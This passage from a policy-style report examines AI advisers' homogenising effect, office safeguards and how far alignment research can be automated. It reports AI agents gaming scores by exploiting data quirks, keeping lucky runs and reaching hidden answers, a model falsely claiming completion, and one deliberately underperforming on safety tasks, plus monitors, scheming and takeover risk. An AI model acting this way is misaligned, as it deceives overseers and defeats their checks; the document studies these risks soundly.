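Advisers can also narrow the range of what people think of, even when no answer is wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored how similar two answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from a single model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, the models overwhelmingly wrote that time is a river. Two models from different companies used several identical phrases to describe the same range of iPhone cases.

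Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the effect. The original study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, which naturally score very low, and the current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that this baseline is not matched. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. A real effect remains, since pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Time is also a topic that draws unusually uniform answers, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may only be repeating a human habit.

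To settle that, researchers need to know how much people's answers vary. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that most of the submissions came from AI. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' answers on creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. So AI advice probably narrows the range of ideas, though by less than the first figures suggested.

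In science, the concern is which topics people study. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used software to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers had used AI. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But papers that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics, and follow-up work on them involved 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. The researchers found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data.

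Most of those papers used older kinds of machine learning, not chatbots, and the study can't show that AI caused the narrowing. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and more cited. This is compatible with narrowing, because each paper can combine ideas in a new way while the papers together concentrate in fewer fields. Research on monitors could narrow in the same way, with hundreds of tests for forbidden actions that a script can score, such as deleting a file, and hardly any for slow manipulation of a colleague.

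### Safeguards inside the office

The analysts already write down their own forecasts and objections before they consult AI, and they can do the same for any other judgement. Participants in both the mock budget and Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks recorded a first choice and the chatbots still swayed them, but a record lets the office see how far its analysts moved. For example, the ten analysts' first estimates of some risk might run from 15 to 75 per cent, and their second estimates, after consulting AI, from 35 to 45. If the conversation logs show that all ten were given the same striking statistic, somebody can check it. If it is wrong, the office still has the ten original estimates.

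Using models from different developers protects against deliberate bias, because a company that slants its own model has no control over a rival's, and comparing the two could reveal the slant. The correlations above show that this approach protects much less against mistakes that all developers' models make. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* suggests pairing a leading model with a weaker, openly available one, because their errors correlated at only 0.07. But weaker models are wrong more often, and the most independent panel did not always give the most accurate vote.

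A second model is better used to find questions worth a person's time than to outvote the first. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent on legal questions, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, but at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions. A lone dissenting answer is usually wrong, but an analyst who looks into it will sometimes find an error that the other 14 models share.

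An adviser told to disagree can supply objections that nobody in the room wants to raise. The evidence for this is indirect. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to think of the metaphor that most models would produce and then choose another, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 to about 35 per cent, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. On competition mathematics, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that giving one model a variety of reasoning strategies did not solve the problem of shared errors. The dissenting adviser should therefore run on a different model. It also needs limits, since a model that tries hard to win an argument makes more claims and gets more of them wrong. The office could ask for its three best objections, with a source for each.

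Keeping AI answers short is an easy safeguard, and the debating experiments support it fairly well. When AI was limited to about 55 words and a minute and a half per reply, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI lost its advantage over the best human persuaders. People also felt they had learned less, so the limit suits conversations about what to recommend better than lessons in statistics.

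The office should keep a full log of its conversations and of the hidden instructions in its software, and let an outside auditor read them. In the persuasion experiments, listeners could not tell which speakers were inaccurate, but the researchers could, because they had the transcripts and checked 466,769 claims from the 2025 trials. Fisher and colleagues compared whole sets of conversations and found differences in emphasis that a single user would hardly notice. An auditor could also compare the hidden instructions with a copy the office approved on the first day.

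Finally, analysts should do some of the work without AI. This guards against the loss of skill seen in the trials of tutoring and coding assistants, and gives the office a baseline for judging its tools. Each week, two analysts could assess a few records without AI while two others assess the same records with it. If the unaided pair keeps raising a concern that the other pair never mentions, the tool may be steering people away from that concern. None of the experiments above tested such a routine over months, so the office would be relying on common sense.

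### Tests for honesty, and persuading people of the truth

An office can use the paired questions described earlier to test its tools for bias before it relies on them. Analysts could take 40 descriptions of safety tests and submit each one twice, once under the name of the developer that built the tool and once under a rival's name. A neutral tool should favour each name about equally often. If the tool gives its own maker the better rating in 28 of the 40 pairs, the chance that a neutral tool would favour its maker at least that often is under 1 per cent.

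Such a test finds only the biases that someone thinks to test for, and few offices would have time to run many. Forethought has proposed public ratings of AI systems, called "epistemic virtue evals", which could spare them much of that work. A reader of its newsletter doubted that people would believe the results. The reader wrote that half the public might see a perfectly fair model as left-wing and the other half as right-wing, so the tools need a model whose training data anyone can inspect. Forethought replied that trust matters and that developers will partly find out as they go. Open data would make deliberate bias easier to find but would not remove the mistakes that models learn from ordinary human writing, which Spiro's results suggest are common.

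Finnveden's Forethought essay also proposes norms for AI that talks with people and answers their questions. Developers would publish the rules that govern what their models say. Independent evaluators would report what share of a model's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false, whether lie-detection tests suggest the model is being dishonest, and how often it contradicts itself across audiences. Laws might ban companies from paying for another company's AI to speak well of them, and ban AI from systematically telling different audiences contradictory things.

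Finnveden is warier of a law against blatant falsehoods. It might do good with a high threshold and reasonable judges, but politicians could also use it to push their own agendas. The same caution applies to the invented office, because it works for a government that may want the model released. Evaluators outside the government should therefore also check the office's advisers.

One of Finnveden's goals is *asymmetric persuasion*, meaning that AI should be much better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. Developers are unlikely to reach it by accident, because it is easier to measure whether a model has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. In 2024 Finnveden pointed to a test in which models seemed significantly better at arguing for the truth. In the 2026 debating experiments, however, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally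 persuasive. A model that argues for the truth may have more good evidence to offer, even though its listeners cannot tell good evidence from bad.

Researchers can measure the asymmetry by having a tool argue for true statements with some people and false ones with others. Suppose a chatbot moves people 12 points towards true statements and 10 towards false ones. A second version has to argue in short steps that the listener can check, and it moves people 9 points towards true statements and 3 towards false ones. An office should prefer the second version, although it is less persuasive, because the gap between true and false statements is 6 points instead of 2. Finnveden expects research on scalable oversight to help build tools like this, because it would let people doubt an AI's unsupported claims while still accepting arguments whose steps they can spot-check.

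## What automated alignment research still needs from people

The safeguards described so far protect the invented office from its own tools. The developer's safety case raises a different problem, because AI agents did most of the alignment research behind it. The analysts have to decide how much to rely on that research and which parts a person must judge. Two sets of experiments at Anthropic in 2026 show how much of alignment research AI agents can already do.

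### A strong model with a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem called *weak-to-strong supervision*, which is to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one that makes many mistakes. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In the main experiment, the weak and strong models had to pick the better of two chatbot answers.

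The researchers scored each method by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the weak teacher picks the better answer 60 per cent of the time, and the strong model would do so 80 per cent of the time if trained on correct labels. If the strong model instead learns from the weak teacher and reaches 70 per cent, it has recovered half of the gap and scores 0.5.

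Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23, which would be 64.6 per cent in this example. The agents reached 0.97, or 79.4 per cent, in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and use the scores to guide their search, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting the test data closely.

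The methods did less well on other tasks and in production training. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still double the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

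Wen and colleagues can partly explain the two failures. The second-best method relied heavily on the guesses the strong model made before training, which were much weaker on coding than on mathematics. In the production trial, the untrained model's preferences between answers were also too weak to correct the teacher's mistakes, and the team suspects that its way of asking for those preferences was too crude. Someone who understood how the second-best method worked could have predicted the trouble with coding, but not from its score alone.

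The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, kept lucky runs, and sometimes got hold of correct answers that the researchers had meant to hide. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries, but they had not predicted the tricks, and when they patched the set-up the agents found new ones. Anthropic concludes that automated research needs evaluations that agents cannot tamper with, and people to inspect both the results and the methods. It also notes that the problem it chose was unusually easy to automate because a single number measures success.

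People also helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without this, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers. Telling the agents which steps to follow made them do worse.

### Ten known alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this work to ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open-weight model. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model's performance and a perfect result it closed. They combined this figure across three to five benchmarks so that a method that failed to improve any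 one of them scored zero. They also hid one benchmark from the agents for a later check.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the problem. On all ten problems, the leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

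Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20 per cent. This comparison overstates the agents' lead, because it sets the best of roughly 150 attempts in each run against the average of proposals that nobody could revise after seeing a result. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at 20 per cent. But agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own, so current agents may not need people to suggest methods for problems like these.

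The methods that made the models safer may also have made them somewhat less capable. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but their check could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten problems, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Any one of these falls could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all ten were.

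Another experiment is closer to how an AI company might use these agents. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best result was 65 per cent on an automated audit of all ten problems, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. The early version had already had some alignment training, and the same audit both guided the search and measured its success. The experiment therefore suggests that a weaker model can help align a stronger one on a measure people already trust, but it provides little evidence about problems the audit does not cover.

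A monitor that read the agents' work, including their reasoning, caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these cases involved an agent rerunning the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, and warns that future models may not.

The paper's later title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), makes a narrower claim. According to the paper, the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Agents also cannot optimise against a failure that is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. People chose the benchmarks for the ten failures in the study, reading about 25 examples and 25 model answers before accepting each one.

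### The client who cannot judge the work

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that people's ignorance would be the main obstacle to delegating alignment research. His essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

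The same thing could happen to the office if the minister asks the developer to prove that its model can never cause harm. No evidence could establish that, but the developer's agents might produce a valid proof about a simplified version of the model, and the minister might accept it. Wentworth's main worry is that a client like this doesn't notice the failure, so trial and error cannot correct it. Hiring a better expert does not solve the problem either, because it takes some expertise to tell a good expert from a confident bad one.

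Wentworth thinks better interfaces would help a little, although their designers would need to know which mistakes to prevent. He mainly advises people who hope to delegate alignment research to learn more about alignment themselves, particularly its hardest parts. He does not expect anyone to master it soon, but thinks someone who understands a little more will usually catch a few more errors.

A review published with the essay replies that checking an idea is usually easier than coming up with it, so people can get some value from experts who know more than they do. Wen and colleagues' experience gives this some support, since they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have needed to propose them. But they were unusually well placed to judge those ideas, because they had designed the problem and knew what a real solution would have to do. This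 let them recognise a trick they had not foreseen. Someone who saw only a score of 0.97 would have had no reason to reject a method that ignored the weak teacher altogether.

### Errors that nobody planted

A good client may still miss mistakes, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, considers agents that do research on the next, more capable model. Their research has to produce an estimate of how likely that model is to be *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden aim. Nobody can measure this directly by putting the model in a position to do serious harm and watching what happens, so people have to infer it by combining the results of safer tests.

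Both steps are *hard-to-check tasks*, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is itself unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in such work whoever does it, but give four reasons why people may find an agent's errors harder to spot than a colleague's:

1. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. This removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
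2. Agents make mistakes that people would not make, so reviewers may not look for them. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the tested model that it is in a test.
3. The case for the safety of a very capable model may depend on arguments or concepts that people cannot follow.
4. Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so their errors are more likely to coincide.

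The fourth reason can make an assessment badly wrong even if every study in it is sound. Suppose the office starts with a 50 per cent chance that the model is scheming, then reads ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to one (2¹⁰), and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave and provide no evidence either way if that theory is false. If the office still gives the theory a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance of scheming is about 5 per cent, 50 times as high.

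In many sciences, later work corrects such errors. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and the field abandoned the idea after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on later correction, because the release of a dangerous model could be what exposes the error.

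The four reasons are not equally well supported. The first follows fairly directly from how developers train models. For the second, the paper's evidence that agents make serious errors comes mostly from errors that people can still catch. For example, GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing an impossible coding task in 29 per cent of samples. The third concerns future systems, and Wen and colleagues could still understand their agents' ideas. The fourth has the best evidence from current models. Models from different companies already share many errors, and in Chen and colleagues' study 98 per cent of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique. Human researchers also tend to choose similar methods, but a thousand copies of one model probably do so more.

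Bowkis and colleagues propose, among other remedies, having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check. Researchers would score the new studies by testing whether another agent could predict the original conclusions from them alone. The proposal resembles the office's request that the developer rest its argument on fewer results. But if an agent merely selects the most important existing papers, people have to trust its choice. The office avoided this problem by working out for itself which 40 records the case depends on.

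*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that the main limits on alignment research are structural and that progress depends on building the capacity of institutions. It disputes the view of some researchers and forecasters that more capable AI will speed up this research as fast as it raises the risks, and that most of the work will therefore happen in a critical period of six to 12 months. The paper's argument is plausible for work without a ready-made score, which needs people who can judge it and organisations that let them. The limits seem lower where good benchmarks exist, since a team of three reported the work on ten failures. If the paper is right, a government that waits for better models before training reviewers will start too late.

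### Judging the researcher as well as the research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith points out that people can check AI research by evaluating the process that produced it, as well as the finished product. For example, a reader who cannot follow a string theory textbook can still look at its authors' reputations and at how other physicists reviewed it. People who doubt that anyone can check AI research often think only of reading the finished product.

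The two kinds of evidence work best together. A manager's code review may catch a programmer's innocent mistakes but miss a bug that the programmer has deliberately hidden. If the manager has good reason to think that the programmer is not hiding anything, the review may be enough. Carlsmith describes two ways to gather such evidence about an AI system:

- Researchers can study how its behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't. They might train a model on easy physics problems and test it on somewhat harder ones. If it does well, that is some evidence about problems too hard for them to check.
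- They can look for signs of the system's aims in its reasoning or its internal workings. Even ruling out some kinds of deception would make its research easier to trust.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that such methods might work, but point out that researchers can't show that good performance on easy tasks carries over to a hard one without either a reliable theory of when it does or some way to judge the hard task, which they lacked in the first place.

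Deliberate deception would make matters worse, because a scheming model could behave well on the tasks that people check. Carlsmith thinks people would then need much stronger ways of checking the work itself. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) reports that OpenAI has already caught its model GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. The office should therefore ask the developer how it tested its research agents for this, and what the agents found.

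Carlsmith also argues that agents can continue their research while people evaluate the results as they arrive and step in only when they find a problem. This differs from full deference, in which people no longer have a meaningful part in checking the work. Chen and colleagues' experiment shows how review alongside the research might work. Before seeing any result, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and a second model checked the paper against the code. Reading all 1,601 papers at half a day each would take about 800 working days, but reading the ten winning papers would take five.

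That arrangement suits research because its mistakes are usually reversible. If a reviewer finds a flaw on Friday in an experiment from Monday, the agents can rerun it and whatever they built on it. But a released model may be impossible to recall. Reviewers can therefore lag behind the agents for most of the project, but they have to catch up on the results that matter before release.

### Which tasks need human understanding

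Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they only check whether a number improved. In ordinary science, they can test ideas against experiments or mathematics. In what he calls *conceptual research*, such as philosophy, they mostly have to rely on argument. Alignment research includes all three. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, adds that designing the measures belongs with the conceptual work because nothing reliably shows whether a new measure is good, even though researchers usually design measures alongside their experiments.

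The table applies this sorting to five alignment tasks and gives a judgement about how much people need to understand.

| Task | Example | How people can check it | Human understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a score | Train a small model to refuse disguised harmful requests | Test it on examples the agents never saw | Dispensable for the method |
| Prove a precise statement | Prove that a filter blocks every command on a list | Run a proof checker | Dispensable for the proof, essential for the statement |
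| Explain an experiment | Find out why training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere | Make predictions and run new experiments | Useful |
| Choose what to measure | Design a test of deception for a model that can recognise tests | Mostly by argument | Essential |
| Judge the whole case | Decide whether the evidence shows that a model is safe to release | By argument, until after the release | Essential |

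In the first row, people can use a method they don't understand only if they understand the score, the agents cannot access the hidden examples, and nobody uses the method in settings very different from the test. Anthropic's production trial did not meet the last condition, and this was not apparent from the high score. To use a method on a much larger model, a developer's researchers need either a new test on that model or a good idea of why the method works.

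Understanding is useful in experimental work because it helps people decide what to test next. If several predictions based on an explanation prove correct when they could easily have been wrong, an office short of time can reasonably use the explanation before anyone fully understands it.

People still have to understand the work in the last two rows, because no test will expose a mistake in time. *Automation collapse*, an essay on automating AI safety, similarly argues that if developers use experiments to validate the methods that AI agents invent, people still have to do the work of assuring safety, and that this work will resemble what a human-written method would need. frmsaul's list of tasks for people includes deciding which metrics are worth improving, building threat models and interpreting surprising results. He hopes that automating the easily scored work will leave researchers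 more time for these tasks.

These boundaries may move. Carlsmith proposes automated experiments to improve how people judge conceptual work. Researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance let those people find them. They could also leave recent results in a specialised science out of an AI's training data, then see whether non-specialists working with that AI can reach the same results. If a method passed many such tests, people might need to understand less of the argument in the last two rows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest similar experiments but expect that splitting a hard judgement into smaller ones will still leave some questions that experts disagree on.

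Human judgement is not very reliable on these questions either. Carlsmith thinks people have a weaker record in evaluating conceptual research than in science. One reason for a minister to still trust the analysts over the developer's agents is that the agents may have the same flaws as the model they are assessing. The analysts make mistakes too, but they are less likely to make the same ones, provided they form their views before they ask the AI.

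The office can test its analysts' judgement as well as its tools. Someone outside the office could collect 20 safety claims from past research, ten that later work confirmed and ten that it overturned, and remove anything that gives away the outcome. The analysts would then say which claims they would have accepted on the evidence available at the time. An analyst who guessed would have about a 2 per cent chance of getting 15 or more right. If most analysts do little better than guessing, the office should tell the minister and find someone with a better record to judge the last two rows.

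The analysts can use the sorting to decide where to spend their effort on the eight records that support claims beyond the tests. Suppose that, according to one record, the developer's agents found a training method that cut deceptive answers by 80 per cent. The analysts can rely on a rerun on new examples to check the details of the training. But they need to be able to explain what the developer counted as a deceptive answer, and why fewer in a test should mean fewer after the release, when the model may have more to gain from deceiving someone.

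## Dividing effort between human understanding, automated alignment and delay

By the sixth week, the office has a list of doubts that it cannot settle in time. The minister can give people longer to understand the model, ask the developer for more automated research, or delay the release until one of these is done. Which option helps depends on whether automated research can replace human understanding.

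### Substitutes or complements

Suppose people put 10 units of effort into alignment each month, and the effort of AI agents rises from 10 units to 1,000. Their total progress depends on how the two kinds of effort combine. The last column shows what happens if people then double their effort to 20 units.

| How the efforts combine | AI effort 10 | AI effort 1,000 | AI effort 1,000, human effort 20 |
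|---|---|---|---|
| They add | 20 | 1,010 | 1,020 |
| Square root of their product | 10 | 100 | 141 |
| The scarcer one sets the limit | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Two inputs are *substitutes* if more of one makes up for a lack of the other, and *complements* if having plenty of one makes the other more valuable. Suppose people supply 1 per cent of the total effort and AI supplies the rest. If the efforts add, doubling human effort raises the result by only 1 per cent. If the scarcer one sets the limit, doubling human effort doubles the result, and more AI effort does nothing.

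Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is infinite in the top row, 1 in the middle row and 0 in the bottom row. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives AI-written newsletters that people check and edit as an example of an elasticity of 1. There seems to be no estimate for people and AI agents in alignment research, and a good one would be hard to get. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity between researchers and computing power at AI companies. The estimate was 2.58, meaning easy substitution, when all research computing was counted, and about zero when only experiments close to the scale of the leading models were counted.

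Improving a trusted score comes closest to simple addition, since the agents that tackled ten known alignment failures did no better when they started from a researcher's idea. Explaining an experiment is probably nearer the middle row, because agents can run a thousand follow-up tests but achieve more if somebody has worked out which results would be surprising. Choosing what to measure and judging a whole safety case belong in the bottom row. An analyst who has not had time to decide whether a test measures deception gains nothing from ten times as many results.

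A safety case needs all of this work, so human understanding complements automated research overall, even though AI can replace people in many of the tasks. The balance may shift. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a mix of tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, and assumes the human-only share shrinks as AI improves.

Work that still needs people slows everything else down. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's figure that Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for people. In a 100-minute session, that means 80 minutes of waiting and 20 of work. A model twice as fast would shorten the session to 90 minutes, people who replied twice as fast would shorten it to 60, and removing the people would shorten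 it to 20. Not all of the waiting is lost time, because one person can run several sessions at once. A company can therefore reduce the waiting either by giving people tools that help them understand faster or by no longer asking them, and a company in a race will be tempted to stop asking them because that saves more time.

Companies have already moved a long way in that direction. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that people review about 50 records of agent activity each week out of the 50 to 100 million on its main internal platform, or roughly one in a million. They report that leading companies expect agents to develop their own successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028.

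### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith treats the problem as a race between two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI helps build better AI. In the safety loop, AI that people can use safely improves three "security factors", which make it safe to use the next, more capable AI. The factors are safety progress (the ability to develop more capable systems safely), risk evaluation (the ability to tell how dangerous a development is) and capability restraint (the ability to hold back when safety requires it). The safety loop can succeed by outpacing the capabilities loop or by restraining it.

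If human and AI effort add together in capabilities research but human effort limits safety research, the rise in AI effort shown in the table above lifts capabilities work from 20 to 1,010 and leaves safety work at 10. Carlsmith expects that people would then soon have systems they could not control, unless they held development back for a long time.

One critic denies that there is a safety loop in the same sense as a capabilities loop. The critic sees no evidence that AI helps safety research as much as it helps capabilities research, or that safety has less work left to do. They also argue that commercial incentives favour capabilities, so each advance widens the gap and only a halt could give safety an advantage.

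The critic is probably right about the incentives, but the automated research on known alignment failures shows that a safety loop can run where people have a score they trust. The critic also considers only research, whereas Carlsmith's loop includes evaluating risk and coordinating restraint. AI forecasters that roughly match professionals already help evaluate risk, at least on short-term questions. The critic's case is strongest for hard-to-check work, where nobody has shown that AI can speed up safety as much as it speeds up building.

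Even a well-funded safety loop could fail if people cannot judge the AI's safety work or if the AI sabotages it. Carlsmith adds that an AI capable enough to help may already be capable enough to take over. He therefore hopes for a "sweet spot", a period when AI is good enough to transform safety work but still cannot overpower humanity. He does not assume this period will exist or last long.

If people can delay AI development for only a limited time, the sweet spot is an attractive time to do it. If human effort is 10 units a month and adds to AI effort, a month's delay yields 20 units of safety work when AI effort is 10 and 1,010 when it is 1,000. If human effort is the limit, the month yields 10 units in either case, so waiting for better AI before delaying gains nothing and adds danger. Carlsmith also warns that a plan to race ahead and slow down at the last moment invites doubt about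 whether anyone will slow down, and adds that practicing restraint early could make later restraint easier.

### Deferring to AI

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks people may eventually have to stop checking AIs' work. His Redwood Research post *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026) discusses handing AIs nearly all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. He argues that this may become unavoidable because developers who keep people involved in every decision will fall behind, and because people can no longer contain a hostile system beyond some level of capability.

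The systems must not be scheming, must do good work on vague questions where nobody can check the answer, and must remain *corrigible*, which means accepting correction and shutdown from the people in charge. They must stay that way through the equivalent of decades of human work. Greenblatt hopes they need not be perfect at the start, because systems that are good enough would improve the judgement and alignment of their successors, making each generation safer to trust than the last. He is fairly confident that something like this is possible but unsure how hard it would be. He would hand over to the least capable systems that could do the job, because he expects more capable ones to be harder to align and more likely to scheme.

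Greenblatt estimates that such systems would have a more than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks, given a good start and a lead of about a month over less careful rivals. That figure is a poor guide to the danger of the whole plan, because most of the difficulty is in getting the good start. Greenblatt also mostly assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, and thinks it would account for most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months to spare.

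Time matters because developers would first have to test whether good behaviour carries over to tasks that people can't check. One way is to train a system under deliberately weak reviewers, then have stronger reviewers judge its work. If the work turns out much worse than the weak reviewers thought, the system has learned to satisfy reviewers rather than to do good work, and probably does the same with the best reviewers available. Such tests take a lot of human judgement, which AI cannot easily speed up until people trust it, so in the table's terms, people set the limit on preparing to do without them. Greenblatt expects the tests to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months, and much easier with a few years.

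### Halting, and making people more capable

Others conclude that people should not hand over this work to AI at all. Carlsmith quotes an early 2024 account of the views of Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They thought humanity should stop attempting technical alignment until it had enhanced human minds, for instance by *uploading* (running a copy of a person's brain on a computer). On this view, AI cannot safely help with alignment until somebody has largely solved it, and people today are not able to solve it.

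If human ability is the limit, raising it is the right remedy. The main difficulty is that enhancing people could take decades, and a global halt would need to last as long. Greenblatt, too, considers a multi-decade pause and emulated minds possible ways out, but probably harder to reach than good deference. Carlsmith thinks giving up on AI labour would be foolish on current evidence, although he accepts that it might eventually turn out to be right. He adds that AI could speed up the brain research that enhancement depends on, so the two plans are not wholly opposed.

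A shorter delay has wider support. In a later essay, Carlsmith argues that time matters even if AI does most of the alignment work, because the AI also needs time to do it. He wants governments to "build the brakes" so they can slow development if the evidence justifies it.

Carlsmith uses invented figures for the risk of extinction to answer the usual objection that a country that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. In this example, the risk is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Suppose your country values a surviving world that it leads at 100, one that the rival leads at 50, and a shared one at 80. If the rival rushes, rushing is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 and holding back is worth 0.4 × 50 = 20. If the rival holds back, rushing is still worth 50 but holding back is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72. Each country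 then wants to do what the other does, so persuading both to wait is easier than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by rushing whatever the other does.

The result depends on the values chosen. A country that valued the shared world at less than about 56 would rush in any case, and so would a government that did not believe in the danger. Carlsmith also concedes that international restraint could concentrate power, give ground to authoritarian states or provoke a backlash. He is more optimistic about regulation within one country, where a government can hold every company to the same rules.

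The minister controls only one country's release, and if another company is likely to offer an equally capable model within three months, delay gains less. It also gains little unless somebody uses the time. The office can sort its remaining doubts accordingly:

- If nobody has tested the monitor on tasks longer than a day, the developer's agents can run the tests within days, and the release need wait only for the results.
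- If nobody in the office can explain one of the eight records that support claims beyond the tests, an analyst or an outside specialist needs more time with it.
- If nobody can say whether the developer's test of deception measures deception, more runs of the same test won't help. The minister should delay the release and pay people to work on the question.

### Building the tools sooner

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want people to speed up the development of helpful tools now, and base much of their case on timing. For example, if AI agents will be able to write convincing but flawed safety cases by March 2028, and a tool for finding the flaws would otherwise arrive in May, speeding up its development by three months would give reviewers the tool in February, before they need it.

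They also expect the market to leave gaps. Companies will pay for a tool that finds bugs in code, but a tool that tests whether a regulator has understood a safety case has few buyers. Greenblatt similarly sees little commercial pressure to improve AI's judgement on questions with poor feedback. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting examples of good work and known mistakes to train on, writing benchmarks, improving interfaces and persuading companies to set aside computing power. They thought about 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should make this their focus in 2025, and that more than half might do so later. One group can start this work alone, whereas slowing a dangerous technology usually requires many groups to agree.

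The most serious objection is that such work may speed up AI in general. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) replies that this depends on the tool. A negotiation assistant is peripheral to AI progress, and although it might attract investment to AI, it would also draw talented people away from core research, so its net effect is probably tiny. Automated research could have a real effect, so Forethought would weigh the benefit of having it sooner against the value of the time lost. This reply is convincing for tools that teach officials or trace claims to their sources. Automated alignment research is harder to defend in this way, because an agent that can improve an alignment score can probably improve other scores too.

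Another objection is that these tools will arrive anyway. Companies may fill the gap, a later model may do the job cheaply, or a new kind of AI may make the work obsolete. Forethought accepts that lasting gains will be rare, but says a temporary lead can matter at a critical moment and the market might take a year or two to catch up. It advises choosing tools that companies neglect, work that depends on human input, and datasets that stay useful when models change. By that standard, a collection of safety claims that later proved right or wrong is a better use of effort than another general forecasting bot, which many teams are already competing to build.

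### Handing over by degrees

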